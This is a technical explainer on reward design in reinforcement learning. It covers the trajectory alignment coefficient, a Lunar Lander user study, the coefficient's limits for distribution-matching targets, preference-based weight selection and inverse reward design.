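The trajectory alignment coefficient needs no reference reward. A person looks at pairs of episodes and chooses the better one in each, and the designer counts how often the reward's totals give the same answer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines the coefficient as

(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀) )

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ the pairs that only the person ties. The result runs from −1 to 1. With 12 agreements, 2 disagreements and one pair that only the reward ties, it is 10/√(15 × 14), or 0.69.

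*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights in Lunar Lander, a simulated task of landing a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, all participants saw the new total reward for every clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

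In the group with the coefficient, agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% in the group without it. The first group also reported a workload about 30% lower. But these averages come from very few people. The group without the coefficient had five people, and its 20% average, with a reported standard error of 20 points, means that one person's reward succeeded essentially every time and the other four essentially never did. One more good reward in that group would have doubled its average. The p-value was 0.042 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

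Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. Muslimani and colleagues then used a computer to learn the eight weights from all 148 judgements. Agents trained with those weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, while agents trained with the task's standard reward did so 100% of the time.

When an agent is meant to match a target, the coefficient can be low even if the target is correct. Suppose a designer wants the agent to spend 70% of every ten-step episode in the workshop. The designer ranks an episode with seven workshop steps first, one with five second and one with ten last. With log p*(s) as the reward, the correct 70/30 target gives these episodes totals of −6.1, −7.8 and −3.6, in that order. The episode ranked last gets the highest total because total reward is highest when the agent stays in the most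 likely state. The totals match the designer's ranking on one pair of episodes and reverse it on two, so the coefficient is −0.33.

The next table compares this target with three wrong ones. The coefficient in the last column instead uses a score for how close each episode's split is to the written target, measured by KL divergence.

| Written target | EPIC distance from 70/30 | Coefficient, total reward | Coefficient, closeness to target |
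|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 (correct) | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
| 99/1 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| 52.5/47.5 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30/70 (reversed) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ordinary coefficient is higher for the reversed target than for the correct one. Scoring episodes by closeness identifies the correct target, and also lowers the coefficient for targets that are too strong or too weak. This scoring makes sense only if the designer cares about the split within each episode, not just the average over many episodes.

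Several recent methods use preferences to choose the weights. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, ask for preferences between imaginary episodes, each described only by its total for each reward term, so collecting the preferences doesn't require running a robot. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses preferences to narrow the weights to a region consistent with them.

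Preferences of this kind show which episode is better but not by how much. If a set of weights agrees with every answer, the same weights multiplied by ten also agree, but after exponentiation they define a very different target. In one version of their method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit the total size of the weights with a number they choose. That is harmless for a reward maximiser, but a designer who wants an agent to match the resulting target distribution would also have to ask how much more time the agent should spend in one situation than in another.

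### Treating the written reward as evidence

To treat a written reward as evidence, inverse reward design needs a model of how well people write rewards for the environment they design in. In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, if w is the intended set of weights, the probability that the designer writes a different set w̃ is proportional to

exp( b w·φ̃ )

Here φ̃ lists the average total of each reward feature that an agent would collect in the design environment if it followed the written weights, and b represents the designer's assumed skill. The method uses the written weights to infer a range of likely intentions.

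In one example, a designer tests a robot on maps with dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The reward has no term for lava because the test maps contain none. The robot would behave the same on those maps whether the designer wanted it to avoid lava or didn't care, so both intentions remain plausible. When the robot meets lava on a new map, it plans for the worst case among the plausible intentions and goes around the lava.

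This worked well in small grid worlds, even when the robot received only raw sensor readings and had no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the method had to infer intentions from behaviour planned on the classifier's output instead of the raw readings. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about cases where the likely intentions conflict.

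The method can reveal preferences that were never tested in the design environment, but it is poor at catching mistakes that affected behaviour there. In Fetch's training environment, blocks can fall off the table. With the sign as printed in the formula, an agent would gain reward by knocking them off, so the method would treat the formula as evidence that the designer wanted fallen blocks.

It could be more informative for D'Claw. If the entropy coefficient of 250 applies as printed, a moderate penalty on joint speed barely affects how the hand moves. Many different speed weights would then remain plausible, and the designer could see from this that training had not tested the preference for lower speeds.

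To use the method on a matched target, a designer would have to change how the method models the agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume an agent that chooses whole trajectories with probability proportional to the exponential of their total reward. A matching agent instead tries to match a distribution over states, so φ̃ would have to come from the policy that best matches the written target. Their version already has to solve a planning problem for each set of weights it considers, which they name as the main obstacle to using it in complex environments. Matching would make each problem harder because the reward changes with the policy.
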